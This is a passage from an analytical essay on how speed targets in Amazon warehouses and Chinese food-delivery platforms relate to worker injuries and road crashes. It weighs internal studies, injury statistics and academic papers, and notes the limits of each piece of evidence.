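- In some facilities, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first speed write-up and more than doubled after a second or a final warning. The team suspected stress and fear of dismissal.
- The pause in speed write-ups helped to bring injuries down.
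- For an average full-time worker, every 15 additional hours of flexible time, meaning time off of any kind, reduced the likelihood of a reported injury by 15%.

With so many workers, these patterns are unlikely to be due to chance, but their cause is hard to establish. Amazon did not choose at random who received a write-up, and the pandemic changed much more than discipline. Austin Nichols, an economist on another Amazon team, later testified that Soteria had failed to control for other factors, and disagreed that the pause had caused the fall in injuries.

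The finding on write-ups has another possible explanation. A worker with a sore back may slow down, get a write-up for being slow and only then report the injury, so the write-up would come before the report without causing the injury. The team included injury history among its variables, but this would not capture pain that a worker kept quiet about.

The result for flexible time is based on reported injuries. Someone who can stay home with a sore shoulder may recover and have nothing to report, which is a real benefit. They may also be injured and not report it. People who take more time off also spend fewer hours lifting.

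The team asked to continue the pause in write-ups while it kept studying them, and apparently also to test more flexible time at a limited number of sites. Amazon's leaders turned down both requests. Comparing sites with different policies would have addressed many of these doubts.

### A new objective for the same team

The leaders asked instead for ways to reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. By August 2020, the team was working on what it called the "injury-productivity trade-off". It now looked for the highest rate that would keep the likelihood of injury below a threshold. In symbols (which are not the team's own), the problem is:

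maximize r, subject to p(r, z) ≤ p₀

Here r is the rate, z stands for everything else the company can change, such as staffing and time off, p is the daily likelihood of injury, and p₀ is the threshold.

The team set out to keep injuries among pickers in robotic warehouses at their existing level. Its plan called for raising picking from 282 to 341 items an hour, an increase of 21%, though it is unclear whether these numbers are rates or actual pace. The team noted that injuries generally become more likely as rates rise, so the plan included seven other changes to compensate. Among them were raising staffing to 100% of what was needed, 26% above the standard at the time, and increasing unpaid time off by more than 600%. The plan also called for many more write-ups, even though the same document linked write-ups to injuries. The Senate staff saw no evidence that Amazon adopted the plan.

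This objective counts injuries, which makes it better than items per hour alone. Its weakness is that if the threshold p₀ is today's level of risk, every safety improvement allows more speed. Full staffing and more time off could have made picking safer at 282 items an hour, but the plan would have used them to reach 341 with as many injuries as before.

A later Soteria trial suggests that Amazon did not always have to choose between speed and safety. At a warehouse in Washington State, from April to June 2021, some pickers spent at least a quarter of each shift in a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders fell by 50%. The average pace first dropped from 300 picks an hour to 260, but by the end of the trial it was higher than at the start. The trial covered only one site for three months, so the result could partly be luck. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some job rotation, but the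 Senate staff could not establish whether the trial led to this.

### Project Elderwand

Project Elderwand, which began around 2021, produced the picking limit that Amazon declined to impose. Its team asked how much work a picker's lower back can take, whereas Soteria had searched injury records for patterns.

The team estimated that between 1,690 and 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift would push the total compression on the lower back past a recommended level, and proposed 1,940 as the limit. The average worker was making 2,398 picks, and at some sites the number could exceed 3,000. Two half-hour breaks leave nine working hours, so the limit is about 216 picks an hour and the average was about 266. Every robotic-warehouse picker the Senate staff interviewed had a rate above the limit.

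The team estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Going from 2,398 picks to 1,940 is also a cut of 19.1%, so the team may have assumed that risk falls in proportion to picks. According to the same document, each additional 100 picks in a shift raises injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 picks would reduce the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The Senate staff do not reconcile the two figures.

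Either figure shows a rise in expected harm. The difference matters when deciding whether the limit is worthwhile, because one figure implies about five times as many prevented injuries as the other.

Elderwand's strength is that it identifies a physical mechanism rather than relying on comparisons between fast and slow workers, who may differ in other ways. But a limit on compression is based on predicted strain, so someone would still have to apply the limit and count the injuries.

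Amazon ran a small trial. The team proposed using software that already offered workers 30-second breaks on their screens. The software would stop assigning work to anyone on course to exceed the limit. The team planned to measure disruption to operations, and wrote that the sample would be too small to show an effect on injuries.

Amazon says the trial tested whether forced breaks slowed the pace of work and affected musculoskeletal disorders, and that it showed the breaks were ineffective. But in the testimony its lawyers cited to the Senate staff, an Amazon witness said only that the software could not enforce the limit, for technical reasons. If so, the trial shows that this software did not work, and leaves open whether fewer picks would protect workers' backs. Amazon could also have enforced the limit more simply by lowering the rate.

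### Core AI and the case that speed is not the cause

In 2022, the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new shelving unit reached a worker. Amazon's vice president for workplace health and safety had already asked Core AI, an internal team of economists, engineers and scientists, to check Soteria's work. Amazon's leaders then asked Core AI for an independent analysis of the data, which covered May 2020 to March 2022.

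According to Senate staff, Core AI found no statistically significant causal link between speed and injuries. It found that faster workers were hurt less often, and that people who averaged 250 items an hour had just over half the injury rate of people who averaged 100.

Core AI suggested that the explanation was "frailty", defined as a worker's intrinsic likelihood of injury. On this hypothesis, less skilled workers are both slower and more prone to injury, so slowing the robots would do little to protect them. The idea has some basis, since people differ in strength and technique, and a skilled picker may handle each item with less strain.

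The Senate staff object that ergonomics means fitting the job to the worker, and that Core AI had this backwards. That is a good reason to design jobs for people who are easily hurt, but it does not show that the hypothesis is false. The limits that Core AI itself acknowledged are more damaging:

- It had no data on rates, only on pace. It accepted that workers with a high target might rush and get hurt more often. Its study therefore could not test whether quotas cause injuries.
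- It could not follow individuals over time, and compared each worker's pace and injuries on the same day. Someone who slowed down because of pain and then reported an injury would appear in the data as a slow worker who got hurt.

Faster workers can have fewer injuries than slower ones even though working faster raises everyone's risk of injury. The table illustrates this with invented figures for two workers' injuries per 1,000 shifts.

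| Worker | On slower days | On faster days |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 1.0 (at 200 items an hour) | 1.5 (at 250 items an hour) |
| New | 3.0 (at 100 items an hour) | 4.0 (at 150 items an hour) |

Suppose an experienced worker handling 250 items an hour gets hurt half as often as a new worker handling 100, but each gets hurt more often on faster days. Slowing both down would prevent injuries. To separate the effect of speed from that of experience, a study has to compare the same people at different speeds.

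Workers who are already in pain work slowly and receive write-ups for it. This makes write-ups look dangerous in Soteria's data and slow work look dangerous in Core AI's data, which complicates the two teams' results in opposite directions.

A third internal study, by Amazon's Business Intelligence team, compared injury and productivity figures from January 2017 to April 2022. The team found a strong correlation in robotic warehouses but a weak one or none in several other kinds of facility, and could not explain the difference. An Amazon witness called the study unreliable because it left out factors such as how long people had been in the job.

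Amazon dropped a trial of the gap between shelving units after Core AI advised against it. Slowing the robots at some sites and not others would have tested the disputed claim directly. Amazon instead tried holding short safety meetings every two weeks, rather than monthly, for workers in their first six months, and concluded that this reduced their recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

In its public reply, Amazon calls Soteria flawed and inaccurate, and says it never used the document. The Senate staff answer that Core AI examined only the proposal to slow the robots, and did so two years after Amazon had rejected Soteria's first recommendations. Amazon's leaders cited productivity for that rejection in 2020, and the staff found no sign that they doubted the methods at the time. In October 2020, Amazon also cut write-ups from 5% to 3%, which matched a Soteria recommendation, although this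 alone does not prove that Soteria prompted the cut.

Amazon also points to a legal victory. Washington State's labor department had cited the company after finding "a direct connection" between musculoskeletal disorders and Amazon's monitoring and discipline of workers (quoted in the Senate HELP Committee's appendix). A judge heard six weeks of testimony, including criticism of Soteria, and threw out the citations because the department had not established that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal. The ruling should be taken seriously because the judge heard witnesses from both sides, but it does not establish that the pace is safe.

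### Amazon's injury rates since 2019

The table gives Amazon's recordable injury rates in the United States, per 100 full-time workers. Amazon's own figures come from its safety reports, as compiled in the Socialist Project's *Health and Safety* (2024), an article on an advocacy site. Senate staff calculated the warehouse figures for 2019 to 2023 from records Amazon filed with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety agency. The remaining figures come from the Strategic Organizing Center's *Failure to Deliver*, a 2025 analysis of the same federal records by a group affiliated with three labor unions.

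| Year | Amazon's own figure | Warehouses only | Warehouses and delivery sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7 | 9.0 | not given |
| 2020 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 2021 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 2022 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2024 | not given | 6.2 | 6.0 |

Amazon reports that its US warehouse injury rate was 16% lower in 2025 than in 2024, and 39% lower than in 2019. Applying these percentages to the warehouse figures in the table gives a 2025 rate between about 5.2 and 5.5.

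The figures in the columns are close because they are all based on injuries that Amazon recorded. The two sides largely agree on these figures but disagree about what to compare them with. Whether Amazon records every injury is a separate dispute.

Amazon and Sanders also explain the rise in 2021 differently. In its safety report for 2022, Amazon pointed to rapid hiring, which raised the share of employees with less than six months in their role from 39% to 51%. New workers are more likely to develop musculoskeletal disorders. In his letter, Sanders blamed the return to a faster pace as pandemic precautions ended. Both changes happened at about the same time, so yearly totals cannot separate their effects.

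### Why the comparisons differ

Amazon's warehouse injury rate fell by 27% from 2019 to 2023 but barely changed from 2020 to 2023. Amazon measures its progress from 2019, when the rate was 24% higher than two years earlier. The Strategic Organizing Center starts from 2020, the last full year before Amazon announced that it would halve its injury rate by 2025, but 2020 was also the year of the pandemic pause.

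Measuring from 2017 avoids both the peak and the pandemic. The Senate staff's figures imply a rate of about 7.3 that year, so the rate had fallen about 10% by 2023 and roughly a quarter by 2025. The recent improvement is therefore substantial from any starting year, but still far from half. Halving the 2020 rate for all sites would have meant 3.3, and Amazon's reported falls for 2025 suggest a rate of about 5.

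The trend also depends on which injuries are counted. Amazon emphasizes lost-time injuries, which keep people off work. These had fallen by 79% in its US warehouses by 2025, though they were flat in the last year. The Strategic Organizing Center also counts light-duty injuries, after which people return to work but cannot do their normal job. Across all sites, the lost-time rate fell from 2.6 in 2020 to 1.2 in 2024, while the light-duty rate rose from 3.3 to 4.5. Some of the fall in lost-time injuries may therefore reflect injured people doing lighter work instead of staying home, which can be good for them but does not mean that fewer people were hurt.

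The largest disagreement is about which other warehouses to use as a benchmark. In 2023, Amazon's warehouse rate was 6.5:

| Benchmark | Benchmark rate | Amazon's rate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses with 1,000 or more workers, including Amazon's | 5.4 | 20% |
| All warehouses, including Amazon's | 4.8 | 35% |
| All warehouses except Amazon's | 3.7 | 76% |

Amazon uses the large-warehouse benchmark and says the buildings in this comparison average 1,400 employees. The Senate staff reply that only 168 of Amazon's 419 warehouses have more than 1,000 employees. Both can be right, since a minority of very large sites can raise the average.

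A more serious problem is that Amazon employs nearly 80% of the people who work in large warehouses, so the benchmark it compares itself with mostly reflects its own injury rate. If its large warehouses had twice the injury rate of everyone else's, its rate would still be only about 11% above the benchmark.

Comparing Amazon's large warehouses with other companies' large warehouses solves this problem and still takes size into account. Fast Company's *Amazon Says Its Warehouses Have Become Safer* gives the necessary figures, from an analysis by the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group. Among warehouses with 1,000 or more workers, Amazon had 79% of the workers and 86% of the injuries. The ratio of injuries per worker is:

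(86 ÷ 79) ÷ (14 ÷ 21) ≈ 1.63

Amazon's large warehouses had about 63% more injuries per worker than other companies' large warehouses. Building size explains little of the gap. This comparison doesn't adjust for hours worked, so it would be misleading if Amazon's employees worked much longer hours than others.

Amazon has another objection, which is harder to check. A representative told The Nation (2024) that the industry average is inaccurate because competitors report their injuries under different industry codes, which would leave comparable warehouses out of the average. According to the Strategic Organizing Center, Amazon itself moved 393 sites from the warehousing code to the courier code in its 2021 reports, with no discernible change in the work. Amazon says its courier sites had a rate of 6.3 in 2023, below the courier average of 9.7, but its figures exclude the contractors who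 make most of its deliveries.

The gap between injury rates at Amazon's warehouses and those of other companies has also been fairly stable. *In Denial*, an earlier analysis by the Strategic Organizing Center, found that Amazon's rate was 70% higher in 2022. By 2024 it was 66% higher. A persistent gap fits the claim that Amazon's pace is harmful, but it could also come from differences in goods, shifts or workforce.

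Some evidence comes from workers rather than from Amazon's records. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers at 451 facilities (Fortune, 2023). In the previous month, 69% had taken unpaid time off to recover from pain or exhaustion, and 34% had done so at least three times. The survey was online, so workers in pain may have been more likely to take part. Without a similar survey of other employers, we also can't tell how unusual Amazon is.

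### Faster delivery and fewer injuries

Amazon argues that its overall record refutes a trade-off between speed and safety. It says that deliveries became faster over five years while injury rates fell. It attributes the extra speed to keeping products closer to customers and removing steps along the way, not to pushing workers harder.

The argument is right about delivery, because a parcel that starts 50 miles away will arrive sooner than one that starts 500 miles away, however fast the picker works. An operator can therefore compete on delivery time without setting a pace that injures workers.

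But delivery speed and picking pace are different measures. The Senate staff claim that a picker who makes more picks in a shift is more likely to get hurt. Testing that claim against the trend would require knowing how picks per shift changed over the same years, and Amazon's annual safety figures do not include that information.

Weekly changes are more informative in one respect, because Amazon cannot redesign its network in a week. The Strategic Organizing Center counted 1,032 serious injuries at Amazon in the week of its Prime Day sale in July 2024, up from 770 the week before. The number peaked at 1,043 in the week of the Cyber Monday sale in December. Amazon's workers put in more hours during sales, so part of the rise in these counts would occur even if each hour were as safe as usual. Dividing each week's injuries by the hours worked would show how much of the rise the extra hours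 do not explain.

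## How delivery deadlines turn into road crashes

A fast pace in a warehouse endangers the people who work there, but couriers work on public streets, so rushing also endangers pedestrians and other road users. A courier's pace depends on the promised time, the delivery time that a platform's software predicts, shows to the customer and holds the courier to.

One of the most detailed accounts of promised delivery times is an investigation by the Chinese magazine Renwu into the food delivery platforms Meituan and Ele.me, which Chuang (2020) published in English. Renwu's reporters spent half a year on it and spoke to about 30 couriers, who appear under pseudonyms. Their account is good evidence of how the system works in practice, but not of how common the couriers' experiences are.

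### From an order to a late penalty

A meal order goes through four steps:

1. The software predicts a delivery time. Mao, Ming and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform*, studied a platform in Hangzhou that based its prediction on the time of the order, the restaurant and the distance.
2. The customer sees the prediction. The Hangzhou platform's managers said they showed their honest estimate, because a shorter time would mean more late deliveries and a longer one would lose orders. On Meituan, some couriers found that the customer saw an earlier time than they did. In one screenshot, the customer expected the food at 19:12 and the courier had until 19:45.
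3. The software assigns the order to a courier and bundles it with others. Meituan's software usually gave one courier three to five orders at a time.
4. The platform penalizes lateness. Gig couriers, who could choose their own orders, lost half the fee if they were even a minute late. Couriers attached to a delivery station had to keep their late orders to about 3%.

Bundling lets fewer couriers carry more meals, but it makes the deadlines hard for a courier to check. A courier with five orders has five pick-ups and five drop-offs, and must collect each meal before delivering it, which leaves 10! ÷ 2⁵ = 113,400 possible sequences. (The English translation gives 11,000, probably a slip for 110,000.) At one Meituan station, the software assigned each courier at most 12 orders, but the manager could add more by hand, up to 26.

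Bonuses further raise the cost of a late delivery. In one city, a Meituan courier who delivered 200 orders in a week, with 97% on time, earned an extra 220 yuan. A seventh late order would lose the courier that bonus, which is about the pay for 34 deliveries at 6.5 yuan each, the amount another courier remembered earning for one.

A former station manager recalled that Meituan's longest time limit for a 3-kilometer delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Riding 3 kilometers at 15 kilometers an hour takes 12 minutes. Couriers spend the rest of the time finding the right door, queuing for elevators and waiting for the kitchen, and one waited 40 minutes for a soup.

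If the software allows 26 minutes for all of this and the kitchen runs five minutes late, the courier has seven minutes left to ride 3 kilometers. That requires an average speed of almost 26 kilometers an hour, including stops at red lights. The national standard limits electric scooters to 25 kilometers an hour. A Meituan algorithm expert acknowledged that cooking times are very hard to predict, but the courier has to make up the lost time, because riding is the only part of the job that a courier can easily speed up.

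One courier in suburban Shanghai estimated that riding against traffic saved five minutes a delivery. If this gets a meal there on time, the trip passes the three-part test when compared with the same trip ridden within the rules: the platform meets its target, the courier is more likely to hit someone, and the time saved comes from the dangerous shortcut.

Sometimes the software itself routed couriers against traffic. A video blogger who worked for Meituan for less than a week found that its navigation gave her walking directions, which ignore the direction of traffic, and calculated her delivery time from the shortest route. Another courier had a screenshot of directions to ride against traffic for nearly 2 kilometers.

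### Why speed enters the objective

Platforms want punctual deliveries because late ones lose customers. Mao and colleagues analyzed 40,786 orders that the Hangzhou platform received in July and August 2015. They used the time until each customer's next order to estimate how many orders would follow:

- Overall, a delivery 10 minutes earlier went with 1.03 more orders a month from that customer.
- When a delivery was already early, another 10 minutes added only 0.74 orders.
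- When a delivery was already late, another 10 minutes cost 2.70 orders.

These results imply that unpredictable delivery times lose a platform orders. Suppose half of its deliveries come 10 minutes early and half come 10 minutes late. Each customer would then place an average of (2.70 − 0.74) ÷ 2, or about one, fewer orders a month than if every delivery came exactly on time. The platform can promise later times, but it then risks losing customers who don't want to wait. It can also keep the promised times and press couriers to make up for every delay.

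The study controlled for weather, traffic and restaurants, and used statistical methods meant to separate cause from coincidence. But it covers only two months in one city. It also measures arrival against the promised time, so it doesn't show how much a platform would gain from promising faster delivery.

At the end of 2017, according to Chuang's translation, Meituan's technology team wrote that four couriers could do work that used to need five. The team named efficiency, experience and cost as the three measures the platform optimizes. Safety isn't among them, which makes it an omitted attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense.

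Couriers can deliver faster without taking more risks. Mao and colleagues found that 30 more days of experience cut a courier's delivery time by 5.1 minutes, and that knowing the area cut it by 3.3 minutes. In their simulation, a platform that used this knowledge to assign orders, and gave extra weight to avoiding lateness, received 1.1 more orders per customer per month than one that minimized distance.

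However, some of what couriers learn may be how to break traffic laws. One courier Renwu interviewed obeyed all of them when he started in Beijing, and lost pay for lateness every day. Once he had more experience, he was rarely late, and riding against traffic no longer bothered him.

### How rule-breaking could shorten the next deadline

If the software learns from past delivery times, couriers who break traffic rules can shorten the deadline for everyone else. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes within the rules and 25 minutes against traffic, and each month the software sets the deadline to the previous month's average time. Even with a 30-minute deadline, 20% of couriers go against traffic, and another 20% join them for each minute cut from the deadline.

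| Month | Promised time (minutes) | Couriers who break the rules | Average time recorded (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20% | 29 |
| 2 | 29 | 40% | 28 |
| 3 | 28 | 60% | 27 |
| 4 | 27 | 80% | 26 |
| 5 | 26 | 100% | 25 |
| 6 | 25 | 100% | 25 |

By the sixth month, a courier who obeys traffic laws is five minutes late on every trip. The software only recorded how long deliveries took, and nobody at the platform decided to require illegal riding.

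The outcome depends on how strongly couriers respond. Let s₀ be the share who break the rules at the start, and let k be the minutes that the shortcut saves, multiplied by the extra share of couriers who take it for each minute lost. If k is below 1, the share of rule-breakers settles at:

final share = s₀ ÷ (1 − k), or 100% if that is lower

In the table, k is 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the promised time keeps falling until every courier breaks the rules. If each lost minute led only another 10% of couriers to break them, k would be 0.5. The share of couriers breaking the rules would then settle at 40% and the promised time at 28 minutes.

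The loop also depends on how the platform turns past delivery times into a promised time. A platform that tolerates only 3% late deliveries would probably promise a longer time than the average. If it promised a time that 97% of past deliveries had met, careful couriers would keep that time at 30 minutes as long as they made more than 3% of the deliveries. The loop would start only after almost all of them had quit or started rushing.

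### Whether any platform has confirmed the loop

The magazine Renwu claimed that couriers' own data help push them to deliver faster, but the platforms have not confirmed it. Their algorithm teams refused to discuss it with the magazine, and a Meituan engineer called the information a trade secret.

In August 2026, Meituan told the news site Sixth Tone that it had previously estimated waits at red lights using offline data and algorithmic prediction (*China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights*, 2026). Meituan did not say whether the data included couriers who ran the lights. If the data did include them, the estimates would have been too short.

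Promised times could also have fallen for other reasons. Better bundling of orders saves time, and so does having more couriers near each restaurant. Or managers may have decided to shorten the promised times. The former station manager remembered three notices from Meituan to speed up between 2016 and 2019, and cuts as large as 15 minutes in a year look more like management decisions than the result of software learning gradually.

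The feedback loop is therefore plausible but unproven. The case against tight deadlines does not depend on it, because a courier running late has the same reason to hurry whether a manager or the loop set the deadline.

### Do delivery platforms cause crashes?

*Algorithm-Driven Delivery and Urban Traffic Externalities* (2026), a conference paper, has the strongest research design. It applies a method called difference-in-differences to the staggered rollout of China's dominant delivery platform, comparing the change in accidents in places the platform has entered with the change over the same period in places it has not. For example, if accidents rose from 100 to 130 in the first group and from 100 to 110 in the second, the estimated effect of entry would be 20 additional accidents.

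The paper concludes that the platform's entry significantly increased urban traffic accidents, but its abstract gives no figure for the increase.

Platforms may choose places where traffic is already growing. To account for this, the paper matches places that were similarly likely to get the platform. It also uses instrumental variables, which are factors that influence when the platform arrives but don't affect accidents in any other way. Such factors are hard to find, and the result is only as convincing as the ones chosen.

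Even a perfect estimate would measure the effect of the platform's arrival, not of its algorithm alone. A new platform puts more scooters on the road at mealtimes, and some of them would crash even if every courier had an hour for each order. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China*, a 2026 review, notes that traffic injuries cluster during peak order periods, at night, in bad weather and on congested roads. Couriers would face these dangers under any deadline, though a strict one makes them worse.

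The conference paper attributes crashes to deadlines because people tend to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and a courier about to miss a deadline faces a loss. As evidence, it reports larger effects where the platform's algorithm caused more friction, customers were less patient and couriers were more economically vulnerable. This pattern fits the explanation, but those places may also differ in how many orders they generate.

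#### Police and media records

Shanghai's police counted 325 accidents involving parcel and food couriers in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries. They had counted 117 in all of 2017 (TechNode, 2019), so the annualized rate rose more than fivefold.

Much of the increase must come from growth in the business. *Food-delivery behavior under crowd sourcing mobility services* (Fan, Yao and colleagues, 2022) cites industry figures showing that online food orders in China grew by about 61% a year from 2015 to 2019, or about 2.6-fold in two years. If Shanghai's deliveries grew at that rate and the police counted consistently, accidents per delivery roughly doubled. Both assumptions are doubtful, especially since the police figures include parcel deliveries.

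Media reports show more about what couriers were doing when they crashed. *Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving professional delivery e-bike riders* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,417 crashes involving couriers with 17,025 involving other e-bike riders in China between 2009 and 2023.

| Contributing factor | Couriers' crashes | Other e-bike riders' crashes |
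|---|---|---|
| Distracted riding | 27% | 17% |
| Speeding | 18% | 12% |
| Riding in the opposite lane | 15% | 6% |
| Malfunctioning tires | 40% | 20% |

The first three rows are what we would expect from couriers who are short of time and take orders by phone. The last row also points to poor equipment. These figures are shares of the crashes that journalists chose to cover, so they do not show how likely a courier is to crash on a given trip.

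#### Surveys and interviews

In New York, about 22% of 1,650 delivery workers surveyed in late 2021 reported an injury on the job, according to CUNY School of Public Health's *Study reveals higher injury and assault rates among NYC food delivery gig workers* (2024). Those on e-bikes or mopeds were more than twice as likely to get hurt as those in cars. People who depended on the work as their main job were at particularly high risk, perhaps because they ride for more hours or can less afford to lose a bonus. *A decision tree model for traffic accident prediction among food delivery riders* reports that 116 of 257 couriers in Thailand (45%) had had a traffic accident, and that 97 of them were injured.

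These numbers don't establish that deadlines cause the crashes, because crashes are also common among couriers who face little penalty for being late. In *Estimating the value of safety against road crashes*, Kavta, Azadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed 202 couriers in Amsterdam and Copenhagen whose company pays them by the hour and only warns those who are consistently late. Nearly 40% had crashed at work. The surveys cover different vehicles and roads, so comparing them can't show how much difference a fine makes.

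Interviews are better for learning how an app affects the way people ride. AcademicJobs, a careers site, summarizes a University of Sydney study in which couriers described checking their phones while riding, rushing through traffic, running red lights and using footpaths. They called the constant notifications a "digital leash" that made them accept orders while riding. This danger is separate from the deadline, so a longer promised delivery time would not remove it.

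According to official figures in the same summary, serious injuries to food couriers in New South Wales rose from 2 in 2017 to 75 in 2020. The number of couriers also grew, and many early cases probably went unrecorded. Macquarie University's *Deliver-Ouch* describes a study of Australian hospital records that confirmed 43 injured cyclists as delivery workers and 153 as other cyclists, but could not classify another 172. If delivery workers made up the same share of the unclassified group, their total would be about 81, nearly twice the confirmed count.

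### Harm to couriers and harm to pedestrians

Couriers and pedestrians are both outsiders to an objective that counts only punctual deliveries, but surveys of couriers leave pedestrians out entirely.

In the media reports that Zhang and colleagues studied, couriers hit pedestrians in 37% of crashes, more often than they hit anything else. The other shares in the summary suggest a similar figure for other e-bike riders. Couriers were less likely than other riders to collide with motor vehicles (29% against 42%) and more likely to collide with bicycles and other non-motorized vehicles (22% against 12%). More of the harm may therefore fall on people who aren't inside a vehicle, though newspapers are also most likely to report fatal crashes with cars.

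In February 2018, an Ele.me courier who was speeding on a road closed to scooters ran over a founder of the emergency departments at two Shanghai hospitals, who died after a month in intensive care. In Jiangxi in 2019, a courier hurrying to complete a delivery ran over a pedestrian, who fell into a coma.

*Hospital-Based Injury Patterns Among Motorcycle Couriers and Pedestrians Struck by Courier-Operated Motorcycles* (Köker, Benli and colleagues, 2026) covers 491 injured or killed couriers and 366 pedestrians hit by couriers, identified from records in Istanbul and Ankara between March 2020 and June 2022. Of the couriers, 111 died. Of the pedestrians, 91 had fractures and 106 needed surgery.

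The couriers' injuries were more severe than the pedestrians', but the hospitals found most of the couriers' cases through orthopedic trauma records, which miss minor injuries. We therefore can't use the figures to determine which group faces the greater risk. Couriers typically got hurt on highways and main roads, while pedestrians got hurt mainly at crossings on inner-city streets, so a measure that makes main roads safer for couriers may do little for people on foot.

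### Ride-hailing as a check

Ride-hailing also spread from city to city, and economists have studied its effect on road deaths for longer. In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi used its staggered introduction across American cities and found that ride-hailing increased traffic deaths, but Anderson and Davis found that it reduced them.

Barrios, Hochberg and Yi measure exposure to ride-hailing by the date it arrived in a city, which treats a city with a few cars like one with thousands. Anderson and Davis used Uber's records of how many rides people took in each neighborhood. American traffic accidents fell steeply until 2010, when ride-hailing started, and then began to rise, so a study based on arrival dates also has to separate the effect of ride-hailing from everything else that changed in those years.

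Ride-hailing can prevent some road deaths while causing others. It makes roads safer when a ride home replaces a drunk driver, but it adds traffic when cars circle waiting for fares or carry people who would have taken the bus. The balance can vary by place and time of day, so both findings could be right about the rides they cover.

This is a reason for caution about the Chinese delivery study, which also relies on entry. A count of deliveries by district and hour would measure exposure better. The comparison also weakens the case against deadlines in particular. Ride-hailing drivers do not usually lose pay for arriving a few minutes late, so if Barrios, Hochberg and Yi are right, a platform can make roads more dangerous without penalizing lateness.

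The comparison has limits because food delivery has fewer safety benefits to offset its risks. A delivered meal may replace a drive to a restaurant, but it seldom prevents someone from driving drunk.

### What platforms have changed

The Chinese platforms Ele.me and Meituan responded within days of Renwu's report in September 2020. According to Sixth Tone's *After Viral Exposé, China's Takeout Platforms Vow to 'Do Better'*, Ele.me said it would let customers give couriers five or ten extra minutes and would stop punishing couriers for lateness if they had good records. Meituan promised an eight-minute buffer.

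One commenter predicted that couriers would use the extra minutes to take more orders. Amazon's plan for faster picking had the same weakness. A longer deadline protects couriers only if the platform does not fill the extra time with another order, and if couriers can earn enough without taking one.

#### Points instead of fines

In April 2025, Shanghai's government brokered an agreement between Ele.me and couriers' representatives on pay, order assignment, time estimates and routes. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, describes it as China's first agreement on platform algorithms and labor rules. Ele.me (now Taobao Instant Commerce) also replaced fines for lateness with a score that rises with on-time deliveries and falls with late ones. By December, Meituan was testing a similar system in more than 70 cities, and JD.com had announced one for 25 cities.

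Replacing fines with scores puts less pressure on couriers if one late order no longer costs them half the fee. But couriers with better scores can earn more, so being late can still reduce their income. How much pressure remains depends on how much income they lose with each point.

Li reports that traffic violations and accidents involving couriers have fallen since the new algorithm was introduced, but gives no numbers. One courier said the app used to send him against traffic but no longer does. That change could prevent crashes even if deadlines stayed the same.

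#### Stopping the clock at red lights

In August 2026, Meituan, JD.com and Taobao's delivery service announced that time spent at red lights would no longer count toward a courier's deadline. Meituan's app uses live traffic-light data and the courier's position, direction and route to extend the deadline by the length of the wait. The estimate shown to customers assumes an average speed of no more than 15 kilometers an hour. Platforms will also allow more time in bad weather, and a slow kitchen will no longer lower a courier's score.

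This removes one reason to run a red light. If a light stays red for 60 seconds, a courier who waits gets 60 more seconds to deliver, so running it gains no time against the deadline. The platform also now measures the wait instead of predicting it, so illegal crossings don't shorten later allowances for red lights.

Even with the timer, couriers aren't paid for waiting. A courier who spends three minutes at red lights on each of 30 deliveries a day loses an hour and a half, which someone paid by the order could use to deliver more meals. Couriers can also still save five minutes by riding against traffic.

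Sixth Tone quotes a courier in Suzhou who said he would no longer have to run red lights, but gives no crash figures. Researchers could use the rollout to compare crashes per delivery in cities that adopted the changes early and cities that adopted them later. Suzhou began on July 31, parts of Beijing on August 13, and Wuxi and Qingdao on August 17, and Meituan expects to cover more than a million couriers by the end of the year. Because the platforms were already operating in all of these cities, the comparison would come much closer to isolating the effect of deadlines than a study of platform entry does, although it could not separate the timer's effect from that of the other changes.

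Competition may have the opposite effect. Caixin Global's *Pioneering Injury Lawsuit Could Finally Hold China's Gig Platforms Liable* (2026) describes a surge in "constrained crowdsourcing" since the food delivery price wars of fall 2025. Under this arrangement, couriers who are freelancers on paper face fixed schedules, order quotas and punctuality targets. A platform can therefore drop its fines and still put more couriers under pressure to be on time.

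### Routes that trade minutes for safety

Platforms could also give couriers safer routes. Navigation apps usually choose the fastest route, even when a slightly longer one would be safer. Kavta and colleagues tested whether the couriers they studied in Amsterdam and Copenhagen would accept a longer route if it was safer.

Each courier made a series of hypothetical choices between a familiar route of 8 to 15 minutes and an app's route of 18 to 25 minutes. The app's route had a 20% to 80% lower chance of an accident or close call, and sometimes came with a bonus of €0.50 to €1.50. On average, couriers would ride about 1.85 minutes longer for each 10% reduction in that chance (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 2.33).

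The couriers would also accept 10 extra minutes in exchange for about €1.80, or €11 an hour, compared with the roughly €15 an hour they earn. The €1.80 estimate is less precise, with an interval from €0.69 to €2.92.

Couriers who felt pressure to be on time were more likely to choose the shorter route. They may therefore ignore safer directions when deadlines are tightest, unless the platform also extends the promised delivery time to cover the longer route. If it doesn't and the meal arrives 3.7 minutes late, Mao and colleagues' estimate implies about one fewer order a month from that customer. An operator that counts only orders would record that loss but not any gain in safety.

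The couriers in Kavta and colleagues' experiment may have been unusually willing to take longer, safer routes. They are paid by the hour, so a longer trip would not reduce their pay, and they chose routes on a screen with no customer waiting. Couriers paid by the order would probably want more compensation for the extra time. A platform would also need a reliable way to estimate the danger of each street, which the experiment assumed.

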